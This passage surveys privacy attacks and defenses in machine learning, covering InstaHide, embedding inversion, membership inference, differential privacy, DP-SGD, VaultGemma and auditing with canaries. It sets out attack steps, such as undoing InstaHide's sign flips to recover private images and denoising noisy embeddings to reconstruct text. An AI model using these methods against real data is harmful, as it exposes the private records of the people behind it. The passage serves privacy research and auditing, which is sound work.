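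encoding = s × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃p₁ + w₄p₂ + w₅p₃ + w₆p₄)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the private images, p₁ to p₄ are the public ones, and the weights w are random numbers that add up to 1. The last step, s, flips the sign of each pixel value at random. InstaHide mixes the labels of the private images with the same weights and makes new encodings for every pass through the training data. It won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

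Its inventors published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private images. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100. The attack had four steps:

1. Replace every pixel value with its absolute value, which makes the random sign flips useless.
2. Train a neural network on other images to recognize when two encodings share a private image. The network was right 91% of the time.
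3. Use the network to sort the encodings into groups, one for each private image.
4. Read the weights from the mixed labels, then search for the private images that best explain all the encodings together.

Mixing more images into each encoding made the attack stronger. An attacker who had the public images could usually recover a private image from a single encoding.

Carlini and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond InstaHide to encodings from which a model can learn many unrelated tasks. An attacker can use the model's answers on those tasks to tell which of two inputs an encoding came from. The result need not apply to an encoding built for one task, such as one that replaces each recording with the single word "complaint" or "inquiry". But developers usually want features they can use for tasks they haven't thought of yet, and the proof applies to those features.

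### Noise that an attacker can learn to remove

A common way to protect text embeddings is to add random noise to each number. The noise usually has a standard deviation of 0.01, which researchers chose because it hardly affects search but badly disrupts vec2text, an attack that reconstructs text by repeatedly correcting a guess. For an embedding of 768 numbers and length 1, the noise vector has a length of about 0.28.

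vec2text struggles because it compares the stolen vector with the vector of its own guess. If the embedding service adds fresh noise to both, the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the attack starts correcting for noise.

In August 2026, *Denoising-Aware Inversion* presented an attack that cleans the vectors first. The attacker can send texts to the noisy service but never sees a clean vector. Sending the same text ten times is enough to estimate the noise level to within about 1%. The attacker then trains a denoising network *h* on noisy vectors *y* by minimizing

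‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *d* is the number of entries in the vector, and div *h*(*y*) measures how closely the network's output follows small changes in its input. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, shows that the score equals, on average, the squared distance between the network's output and the clean vector, so the attacker can measure progress toward clean vectors without having any. For example, a network that copies its input has a first term of 0 and a divergence of *d*, so its score is dσ², the average squared length of the noise.

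Noise can move a vector in any direction, but the embeddings of real sentences occupy only part of the space, so the network can learn to move noisy vectors back toward that part. The attacker feeds the cleaned vectors to a version of vec2text and trains the two networks together. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100 for texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text on noisy vectors | 13 | 8 |
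| vec2text retrained on noisy vectors | 19 | 12 |
| Denoising attack on noisy vectors | 49 | 32 |
| vec2text on clean vectors | 63 | 44 |

On GTR-base, the denoising attack also had a token F1 of 77, compared with 87 for vec2text on clean vectors. The attack worked on medical exam questions, which were not in its training data, with a BLEU score of 49. Doubling the noise without retraining the attack lowered its score on ordinary text only from 49 to 40.

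Adding more noise would eventually defeat the denoising attack, but it would also make search worse. Without a proof, a developer can't know how much noise is enough.

### Defenses tested on the average record

Protections for trained models have also turned out to be weaker than they seemed. Aerni and colleagues found that five defenses leaked about ten times as much as the usual tests suggested. They attributed the underestimate to weak attacks and to averaging results over ordinary records.

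To see how an average can hide the risk to individual photographs, researchers trained 20,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA, the membership attack that uses reference models, detected 4% of all members, but it detected the most exposed photograph's membership 99.9% of the time. The most exposed photographs were odd, such as a boat on land or a person labeled "truck".

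Few developers can train 20,000 models, so the researchers instead inserted 500 canaries, which are records added to the training data to measure how easily an attack detects them. With 64 models and deliberately mislabeled canaries, they got nearly the same result as for the most exposed photograph.

The right canary depends on the defense. Data-free knowledge distillation trains a first model on private images, then uses it to teach a second model with artificial images. Earlier work argued that this protects privacy because the artificial images looked unlike the private ones. LiRA identified 72% of the mislabeled canaries, although the defense had seemed the safest of the five when the researchers attacked ordinary records.

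Another defense, SELENA, came with a partial proof. It trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their answers. For each record, it uses only answers from models that were not trained on that record. The proof was correct for a single record but did not account for what other records could reveal about it. If the data contains a near-copy of the record, the models that answer for the copy may well have been trained on the original. LiRA found 14% of mislabeled canaries without a duplicate and 53% of those with one.

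Developers of these defenses had also compared them with poor versions of DP-SGD, the standard method of training with differential privacy. None of those versions classified more than 80% of the test images correctly. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to reach 88% accuracy. The best of the five defenses was slightly less accurate and leaked ten times as much as this tuned version. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked less than a fifth as much as the other defenses of similar accuracy.

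The formal guarantees were meaningless because epsilon (the numerical privacy limit) was over 3,000 in the first case and over 100 million in the second. The experiments also covered only one image dataset. When the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it no longer protected the most exposed records well either.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A computation M is differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set of outputs S,

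P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is the whole computation, including its random noise. It might train a model or calculate an average.
- D and D′ are the same except for one record, such as one customer's call. Either can be the one with the call, so the limit works in both directions.
- S is any set of outputs that an attacker might look for, such as all the models that have an unusually low loss on that call.
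- Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the probability of such an output. At an epsilon of 0.1 the probability can rise by about 11%, and at 1 it can become 2.7 times as high.
- Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit.

Delta has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise the definition permits some harmful programs. For example, a program that publishes the record of one caller picked at random from a million has an epsilon of 0 and a delta of one in a million. Methods that add bell-curve noise do not fail in this way, because when they exceed the epsilon limit, they usually exceed it only a little.

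Epsilon is easier to interpret as a limit on how much the model can change an attacker's belief. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data included a certain call. If delta is zero, the attacker's odds that it did can be at most e^ε times higher after seeing the model than before. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore end up assigning a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

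| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |

At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to go from even odds to near certainty. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes tests at epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, where an attacker who starts at even odds can become at most 95%, 99.3% and 99.97% certain, respectively. Real attackers may learn far less, but only tests can support that claim.

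Processing a differentially private output can't weaken its guarantee, whatever the value of epsilon. A denoising network can make the output more useful, but it can't reveal more about any record than the guarantee allows.

### Noise on one stored vector

The definition also applies to a single stored vector. In this "local" form, the company adds noise to each customer's vector before storing it, and any other vector the customer could have had must be almost as likely to produce the same noisy result.

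Suppose the vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1, and the company wants an epsilon of 0.9 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. The classical formula for bell-curve noise, which is valid for epsilons below 1, gives the standard deviation for each number:

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Δ is the greatest possible distance between two inputs. It is 2 here, because two vectors of length 1 can point in opposite directions. So

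σ = 2 × √(2 ln 125,000) / 0.9 ≈ 10.8

The noise vector has a length of about 10.8 × √768, or 298, so it is about 300 times as long as the original vector. The noisy vector's cosine similarity to the original averages about 0.003, while the similarity between unrelated random directions typically varies by about 0.036 above or below zero. A search engine could not find anything with such vectors, even with the reduction in noise of about a quarter that a more exact calculation allows.

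The noise in the denoising experiments had a standard deviation of 0.01, about a thousandth of this amount, which was too little to disrupt search or to provide a useful privacy guarantee.

Noisy vectors can still be useful when averaged, because their errors partly cancel. If a company averages 90,000 of them, the noise in the average has a length of about 1. If a trusted party instead averages the original vectors and adds noise only to the result, the noise needs a length of only about 0.003 for the same epsilon and delta. This small amount is enough because one customer can change an average of 90,000 vectors only slightly. Training a model also combines many records, which is why DP works much better for training than for a feature table.

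### Protection against nearby alternatives

Developers who want usable noisy vectors often turn to metric DP, which weakens the promise for inputs that are far apart. Tsai and colleagues give the definition:

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × P[M(x′) ∈ S]

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two possible inputs. If ε is 10, two vectors 0.1 apart have the protection of an ordinary epsilon of 1, but two vectors 1 apart have only that of an epsilon of 10. The method might therefore hide which of two similarly worded billing complaints a customer made, but reveal that the customer complained about a bill rather than asked about a disability discount.

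An epsilon from metric DP can't be compared with an ordinary one, because its meaning depends on the units of distance. A company that reports "epsilon 10" for metric DP also has to say how far apart typical inputs are.

The standard method for metric DP adds noise in a random direction, and the average length of the noise is the number of dimensions divided by ε. For a 768-dimensional vector of length 1, ε must be at least 768 to keep the noise, on average, no longer than the vector. Even nearby texts then get almost no guaranteed protection. In the vec2text example about the artist Nabo Gass, a sentence with the wrong birthday and town had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original, so the two vectors are about 0.14 apart. At an ε of 768, metric DP would allow some outputs to be more than 10³⁰ times as likely for one sentence as for the other.

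Tsai and colleagues' method, SPARSE, compares the embeddings of sentences with and without sensitive words, such as names or diseases, to learn which numbers change most. It then adds most of the noise to those numbers. In tests on six datasets, the attacks recovered less of the sensitive information than they did with two other metric DP methods, and the embeddings remained more useful.

SPARSE adds very little noise to numbers it classifies as irrelevant, so it barely protects anything the user didn't list as sensitive. Its proof gives those numbers extra weight when measuring distance, which makes the privacy guarantee correspondingly weaker for them. SPARSE's ability to hide a disease therefore depends on finding all the numbers that reveal it, and only an attack can test whether it has.

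### Training with noise

DP-SGD protects the records behind a trained model by limiting what each can contribute and hiding the rest with noise. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on some of the data. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, set out how DP-SGD changes each round:

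1. **Sampling.** The program includes each record in the round's batch with a fixed probability *q*, independently of the others.
2. **Clipping.** It calculates a separate gradient *g* for each record in the batch and shortens any that is longer than a limit *C*, by dividing *g* by max(1, ‖g‖/C). If *C* is 1, gradients with lengths of 0.5, 3 and 20 end up with lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.
3. **Noise.** It adds the clipped gradients together and then adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
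4. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by the batch size, or by the expected batch size, and uses the result to adjust the weights.

Clipping matters because a record with a very unusual story may have a huge gradient, and no fixed amount of noise could hide a gradient of unlimited size. Clipping also makes the model learn less from such records.

Sampling adds protection because the attacker doesn't know which rounds used a given record. Suppose a round that used every record would have an epsilon of 1. If each record instead has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the batch, the round's epsilon falls to about 0.0017.

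A program called a privacy accountant then adds up the privacy loss over all the rounds. For 1,000 such rounds, simple addition gives an epsilon of about 1.7. But an output that reveals the maximum in every round is extremely unlikely, so a better formula gives about 0.26, with a delta of 10⁻⁵. Modern accountants track the whole range of possible losses and can give an even lower epsilon.

The privacy guarantee depends on the program matching the assumptions used to calculate it. Wang and colleagues found that several implementations leaked more information than their stated guarantees allowed.

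DP-SGD's guarantee covers the model and anything people later do with it, such as publishing its weights or using it to answer questions. It does not cover the feature table, which DP-SGD reads in its original form and leaves unchanged. In the disputed phone bill example, the company could keep every caller's voice vector unprotected on the same server and still truthfully say that it trained its chatbot with an epsilon of 1.

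### One sequence, one call or one customer

An epsilon means little until the developer says what counts as one record, known as the unit of privacy. A language model usually trains on sequences, which are pieces of text with a fixed maximum number of tokens, so most guarantees treat each sequence as the unit. Developers can also protect a whole document or everything one user contributed.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that if the privacy unit is an example, people who contribute more examples get weaker protection. Suppose a customer called twelve times and the transcript of each call fills three sequences. The table shows what an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero would guarantee this customer.

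| Unit | Units from this customer | Epsilon for the customer | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 36 | 36 | Almost 100% |
| Document (one call) | 12 | 12 | 99.999% |
| User | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A privacy guarantee for individual sequences gives the least protection to customers with the longest disputes, who may have the most to keep private. Protecting each customer as a whole reduces accuracy more, because the developer has to limit everything a customer contributes and there are fewer customers than sequences to hide among.

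Even a privacy guarantee for each user covers only the data that user contributed. If five customers complain about the same neighbor, the model may learn about the neighbor from all five customers' data.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that was then the largest open model pre-trained entirely with DP. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

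The training shows how DP-SGD hides one record among many. Each of the 100,000 rounds used about 518,000 sequences, and the noise added for each weight had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. Across a billion weights, the noise formed a vector roughly 19,000 times as long as the largest contribution one sequence could make. But 518,000 sequences that pushed the weights in the same direction could together contribute far more than the noise, so the model can learn what many sequences have in common.

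In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know" it. This claim is stronger than the guarantee, since an epsilon of 2 allows an attacker's belief that a sequence was in the training data to rise from 50% to 88%. They add that the model can generally provide information that many sequences contain, and that protecting users rather than individual sequences would be better where developers know which data belongs to which user.

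The guarantee is weaker for documents. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and could include the same document up to seven times, although it used fewer than three copies for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee, so epsilon for a sequence that occurs seven times could be as high as 14, which raises the limit on an attacker's belief to practically 100%. The guarantee also does not cover the token vocabulary, because Google had built it earlier without DP.

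Google tested whether VaultGemma would repeat its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, though every earlier Gemma model sometimes had. The test did not cover membership inference.

Training with DP greatly reduced performance. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of Gemma 3, which is the same size but was trained without DP, and GPT-2, a larger model from 2019.

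| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training produces models about as useful as models trained without privacy protections five years earlier. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since Google's privately trained model, VaultGemma, used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2 series.

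VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pre-training data. If a telephone company fine-tunes the model on customer calls without DP, the guarantee does not protect the callers. A company that applies DP only when fine-tuning an ordinary model protects its callers but not the people whose data the original developer used, and *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents the open-source library behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to protect their own fine-tuning data.

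Fine-tuning with DP has its own drawback. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included articles on AI and science that did not exist when GPT-J's developers collected its original training data. The researchers asked the model to write articles on those subjects, and software checked each claim against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that were correct.

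| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with an epsilon of 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy by four or five percentage points, and DP removed more than half of that gain. On the AI articles, the model with an epsilon of 8 did no better than the one that had not been trained on them. These differences are small, and on the AI articles the difference between no DP and an epsilon of 16 was not statistically significant. But human reviewers who checked a sample of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims with DP. Among the articles that the software had rated more accurate, the source supported 54% of the claims from the model trained without DP and 32% of those from the model with an epsilon of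 16.

A developer could easily miss this loss of accuracy, because the DP models often did better than the ordinary one on the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, even though they got more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data, and found that a DP model learned it only if it appeared several times. The guarantee is meant to have this effect, so that the model doesn't learn a private detail from one customer's call. But when the model had not learned a fact, it often made one up instead of leaving it out.

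## Auditing a differential privacy guarantee by attack

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the program matches the algorithm analyzed in the proof. An auditor can test this by inserting a test record, called a canary, into the training data and measuring how often an attack detects it. If the attack succeeds more often than the claimed epsilon allows, the claim is false.

### From attack results to epsilon

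Membership tests usually attack many records in one model, but an audit can attack one canary in many models. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of models trained with the canary that the attack correctly classifies as trained with it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary that the attack wrongly classifies as trained with it.

The definition of DP applies to every set of outputs, so the auditor can choose the set of all models for which the attack answers "yes". Training with the canary produces one of these models with a probability equal to the TPR, and training without it does so with a probability equal to the FPR. The definition therefore requires that

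TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Solving for epsilon gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack outputs "yes" for 30% of the models trained with the canary and 5% of those trained without it. If delta is tiny, epsilon must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. This lower bound holds regardless of how the attack works or whether a better one exists.

The definition works in both directions, so the auditor can also use the "no" answers:

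ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

This helps when the attack is better at ruling the canary out than at detecting it. If it answers "yes" for 99.9% of the models with the canary and 50% of those without it, the first formula gives 0.7 and the second gives 6.2.

### An audit with 2,000 training runs

A simple audit has five steps:

1. Choose a canary and keep the rest of the training data fixed.
2. Train the model 1,000 times with the canary and 1,000 times without it, with fresh random noise each time.
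3. Attack every model. The attack can be anything from a loss threshold to LiRA, but the auditor must set its threshold beforehand.
4. Count the "yes" answers in each group.
5. Allow for luck in both counts, then calculate the bound.

Suppose the attack outputs "yes" for 500 of the models with the canary and 10 of those without it. The rates are 50% and 1%, so the best single estimate is ln 50, or 3.9. But chance may have inflated this estimate, and another 2,000 runs would give slightly different counts.

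Auditors usually allow for this with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact probabilities of getting each count. The 95% interval is 46.9% to 53.1% for the TPR and about 0.5% to 1.83% for the FPR. The auditor takes the least favorable end of each:

ln(0.469 / 0.0183) ≈ 3.2

Each of these bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the direction that would overstate epsilon, so the auditor can be at least 95% confident that epsilon is no lower than 3.2. A delta of 10⁻⁵ would not noticeably change this result.

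This audit would refute a claim that epsilon is 2. It would not refute a claim of 3.5, even though the single estimate was 3.9, and it would provide no evidence against a claim of 8.

No attack could refute a claim of 8 with this many runs. A perfect attack would output "yes" 1,000 times with the canary and never without it, but the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, so the bound would be about 5.6. Even a perfect attack would need about 11,000 runs of each kind to get a bound above 8.

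### Choosing a canary

A DP guarantee covers even the most unusual record anyone could add, so an audit with a typical record may detect little leakage. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) measured this difference for Private Evolution, which generates artificial text resembling users' private text.

In Private Evolution, a server sends the same list of candidate texts to many users. Each participating user's device votes for the candidates closest to the user's own texts. The server sees only the vote totals, with added noise that must hide any one user's votes. It then keeps the popular candidates and generates new ones.

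The researchers added a canary user and replaced 64 of the 8,192 candidates with texts meant to attract that user's votes. They simulated the noisy count a million times with the canary user and a million times without. Each trial involved only a count, so they could run far more trials than an auditor who has to train a model each time. They chose the attack's threshold on separate data and used a stricter confidence level to account for testing five canaries. The proven epsilon was 1.695.

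| Canary user | Candidates added | Audited epsilon, Yelp reviews | Audited epsilon, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | None | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Real person | Paraphrases of the person's texts | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Invented user with random strings | More random strings | 1.11 | 1.09 |

An auditor who tested only real people's data would have found at most 40% of the permitted privacy loss, whereas testing random strings revealed about 65%. The results for real people suggest that most users were less exposed than the proof allows, at least to these attacks.

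The canary also has to match the unit of privacy. Aketi and colleagues inserted a whole user with 64 texts because the guarantee covered users. If a telephone company's guarantee covers single calls, an auditor who inserts twelve related calls and detects them as a group could wrongly conclude that the guarantee is false.

### Many canaries in one training run

Few developers can train a large model thousands of times. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced a method that needs only one training run. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, describe the procedure:

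1. Prepare many canaries and flip a coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how well the model predicts it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If delta is zero, DP limits the chance that any one guess is right to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the same limit as for an attacker who starts at even odds. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 95 right. If epsilon were below about 2.2, the chance of getting at least 95 right would be less than 5%, so the auditor can report about 2.2 as a lower bound on epsilon with 95% confidence.

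All the canaries affect the same model, so their scores are not independent. The calculation is still valid because the coin flips are independent, and DP limits how much anyone can learn from the model about each flip, even if they know all the others.

The method takes far less computing than an audit with many runs, but it usually gives weaker lower bounds on epsilon. By this calculation, even an auditor who guessed correctly for all 5,000 canaries could show an epsilon of only about 7.4. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) got stronger bounds from the same procedure by using the full curve of possible error rates under DP instead of a single pair of epsilon and delta.

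Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, improved the bounds further by using the scores directly instead of converting them to guesses. Converting them discards information, because a canary that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one far above it. Their auditor sees every noisy update during training, measures how far each one points in a canary's direction, and adds up these measurements. The totals should follow one bell curve for included canaries and another for excluded ones. The auditor estimates both curves and calculates the lowest epsilon consistent with them.

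They tested the method on an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 8, trained with 5,000 canaries. Their bound was about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.3 for the original method. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point.

This method's bound is valid only if the scores follow bell curves. The observed scores fit bell curves closely except at the extremes, where there were few scores to check. But with a delta of 10⁻⁵, the bound depends on events too rare to observe with 5,000 canaries. For those events, Agrawal and colleagues rely on a calculation showing that the error would be far smaller than delta under idealized conditions.

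The choice of canaries matters in one-run audits too, because canaries can interfere with one another. If two are similar, including one improves the model's predictions on the other, which makes it harder to tell whether the other was included. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, designed canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on each other. In their main test on an image classifier, the attack used only the final model's outputs. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 5% of ordinary photographs, 22% of photographs with wrong labels and 31% of the designed canaries.

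The attack was no better than guessing on ordinary photographs, so a developer who tested with only those would have found no leak. In a separate test on models trained with differential privacy, the new canaries did no better than those from an earlier design method, but they took about an hour to make instead of four or five days. Dagréou and colleagues acknowledge that one-run audits remain weaker than audits with many runs.

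### What the auditor can see and change

Audits of the same training method can give very different results depending on the auditor's access. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, classify access by what the auditor sees and inserts. An auditor may see the model after every round of training or only the final version, and may insert either a record, such as a photograph, or a gradient directly. An inserted gradient can push the model in one direction as hard as clipping allows in every round, which a real photograph might never do.

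The usual proof for DP-SGD covers all these cases. It adds up the privacy loss over every training round, so it assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. A company that publishes only the final model reveals less, but the proof gives the same bound on its privacy loss.

Dorseuil and colleagues re-ran six published audits, with corrections to the statistics. The table shows results from five of them.

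| What the auditor inserts | What the auditor sees | Training runs | Proven epsilon | Audited epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One canary | Every update | Many | 8 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 canaries | Every update | One | 8 | 4.4 |
| Gradients | Starting weights and final model | Many | 8 | 6.6 |
| A record, with starting weights chosen to increase leakage | Final model | Many | 10 | 8.1 |
| A record | Final model | Many | 8 | 1.1 |

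The audits used different data and models, so access alone does not explain the differences. But the last two rows suggest that the starting weights can matter a lot. An auditor who sees only the final model can get close to the proven limit if training starts from unusually bad weights.

Some of these figures also depend on the assumption that the attack's error rates follow the curve produced by bell-shaped noise. The audit with chosen starting weights used 500 runs of each kind, too few for simple counting to show an epsilon above about 4.9, so its figure of 8.1 requires this assumption. Dorseuil and colleagues use the assumption because it describes DP-SGD well. Modi and colleagues call it a heuristic and warn that it can make an audited epsilon too high.

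In August 2026, Modi and colleagues measured the gap under conditions closer to ordinary use, where the auditor inserts a record, called a canary, and sees only the final model. They trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, at a proven epsilon of 10.

| Canary | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
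| Image built from the pattern that varies least in the data | 3.46 | 2.93 |

These results are all far below 10, even though the researchers used the bell-curve assumption and another shortcut that tends to raise the figures.

The gap between the proven and measured privacy loss exists partly because the proof covers a stronger attacker than the one in these tests. Converting between different definitions of privacy can also make the proven figure higher than necessary. But the auditor may also have used the wrong canary or attack. An audit alone cannot show how much of the gap is real protection and how much is leakage that the auditor missed.

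The near-maximum results for inserted gradients and bad starting weights show that the proven epsilon is not generally a large overestimate. A developer with a proven epsilon of 10 therefore shouldn't report 3.46 as the true figure, but can fairly say that these attacks demonstrated no more than 3.46.

### Choosing the best threshold afterward

An attack's threshold affects the result, so an auditor may be tempted to try hundreds of thresholds and report the highest bound. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues showed that this makes the bound unreliable. A 95% lower bound has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true epsilon, but an auditor who tries many thresholds on the same results and keeps the highest bound is likely to choose one that was raised by chance.

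They simulated audits of a program whose true privacy loss they knew. In one set of simulations, the supposedly 95% bound was too high more often as the number of runs increased, from 1.8% of audits with 100 runs of each kind to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. With 10,000 runs, nearly one audit in five would have flagged a correct program as breaking its guarantee.

The same problem affects one-run audits when the auditor tries several numbers of guesses and reports the best result. The next table compares this practice with the best valid method, using averages over 16 repetitions.

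| Audit | Proven epsilon | Uncorrected bound | Corrected bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, original method | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | −34% |
| One run, original method | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 | −13% |
| One run, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | −33% |
| One run, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 | −15% |
| Many runs, every update visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −93% |
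| Many runs, every update visible | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 | −21% |

Luck explains only part of the drop, because the valid methods are overcautious. In the simulations, their bounds were too high less than 0.5% of the time, although 5% would have been acceptable. The uncorrected figures may therefore be reasonable estimates of leakage, but an auditor can't use them to refute a claim with 95% confidence. Steinke and colleagues had acknowledged this problem in their own paper.

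The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one half of the results and calculate the bound on the other half, but this leaves less data for the bound. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest dividing the results into five parts instead. The auditor chooses a threshold on one part and calculates a bound on the other four, repeating this once for each part. The highest of the five bounds is valid at 95% confidence if each one is calculated at 99%. When they applied this to an older audit whose threshold had already been chosen on separate data, the bounds rose by 16–40%.

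The auditor must also choose the method before looking at the results, because trying several valid methods and reporting the best result would bring the problem back.

### Errors that audits have caught

Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into DP-SGD to test whether audits detect real mistakes. The claimed epsilon was 8 in each case.

| Program | True epsilon | Original one-run method | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
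|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Half the required noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as the proof assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the assumed chance of using each record | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only if its bound is above 8. The newest method detected all three errors, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues detected two, and the original method detected none. A program with a true epsilon of 22 would therefore have passed the original audit.

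Auditors have also disproved claims about real software. Wang and colleagues found leaky DP-SGD implementations in four published training methods, three of which used Opacus, a DP training library from Meta. The researchers traced the problem to DP-SGD's last step, which divides by the actual or expected batch size.

The usual proof leaves out this division. If adding a canary changes the number the program divides by, it also changes the size of the noise in the result. For example, dividing by 1,001 instead of 1,000 makes the noise about 0.1% smaller. This change is too small to notice in a single weight, but an attacker might detect it by measuring the noise across millions of weights. Wang and colleagues found that the leak grew with the number of weights. They audited only small datasets because a sufficiently sensitive audit of a large one would have taken too much computation.

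In their study of privacy libraries, Cebere, Erb and colleagues used a different method that led them to the same part of Opacus. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records every output of the steps that add noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, but makes those steps return the recorded outputs. If anything else in the program changes, private data has leaked without passing through those steps. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the program assumed.

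In Opacus, the expected batch size changed because the library calculates it from the number of records. Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on the definition of neighboring datasets. The number of records is private if one dataset has an extra record, but it can be public if one record replaces another, because the number then stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how serious the leak is. Cebere and colleagues say it shrinks as the dataset grows and treat it as a violation for small datasets. Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee can be significantly weaker than claimed even for large datasets.

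Other errors that Cebere and colleagues found are easier to understand:

- In Diffprivlib, a linear regression program calculated how much noise to add from the lower end of a feature's range and ignored the upper end. For a feature between 0 and 10, it would use 0² instead of 10², and so add no noise to that part of the calculation.
- SmartNoise had a step that limited extreme values, but a later calculation used the original data. One extreme value could therefore have far more influence than the noise was meant to hide.
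- MOSTLY AI's software sometimes ran two noisy steps on the same column but counted the privacy loss of only one, so the true epsilon for that column was twice the reported one.
- Synthcity set the noise to zero for certain settings, which released the exact value.

An ordinary attack-based audit might have detected some of these errors, but it would not have shown which line of code to fix. Inspecting the program's internal steps also takes much less computation than training thousands of models. The tool found an error in SmartNoise's accounting that made the software overstate the privacy loss. This error did not expose anyone, but it could lead users to add more noise than they need.

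Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several other programs, including the DP-SGD code in JAX Privacy. They caution that this does not prove those programs correct, because an error may appear only with untested data. They also stopped examining a program once they found an error in it, so the programs that failed may contain others.

### What a low bound leaves open

If an audit's bound is above the claimed epsilon, the claim is false at the stated confidence. If the bound is below it, the claim may still be false. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) says that an unsuccessful audit is "never a certificate of privacy".

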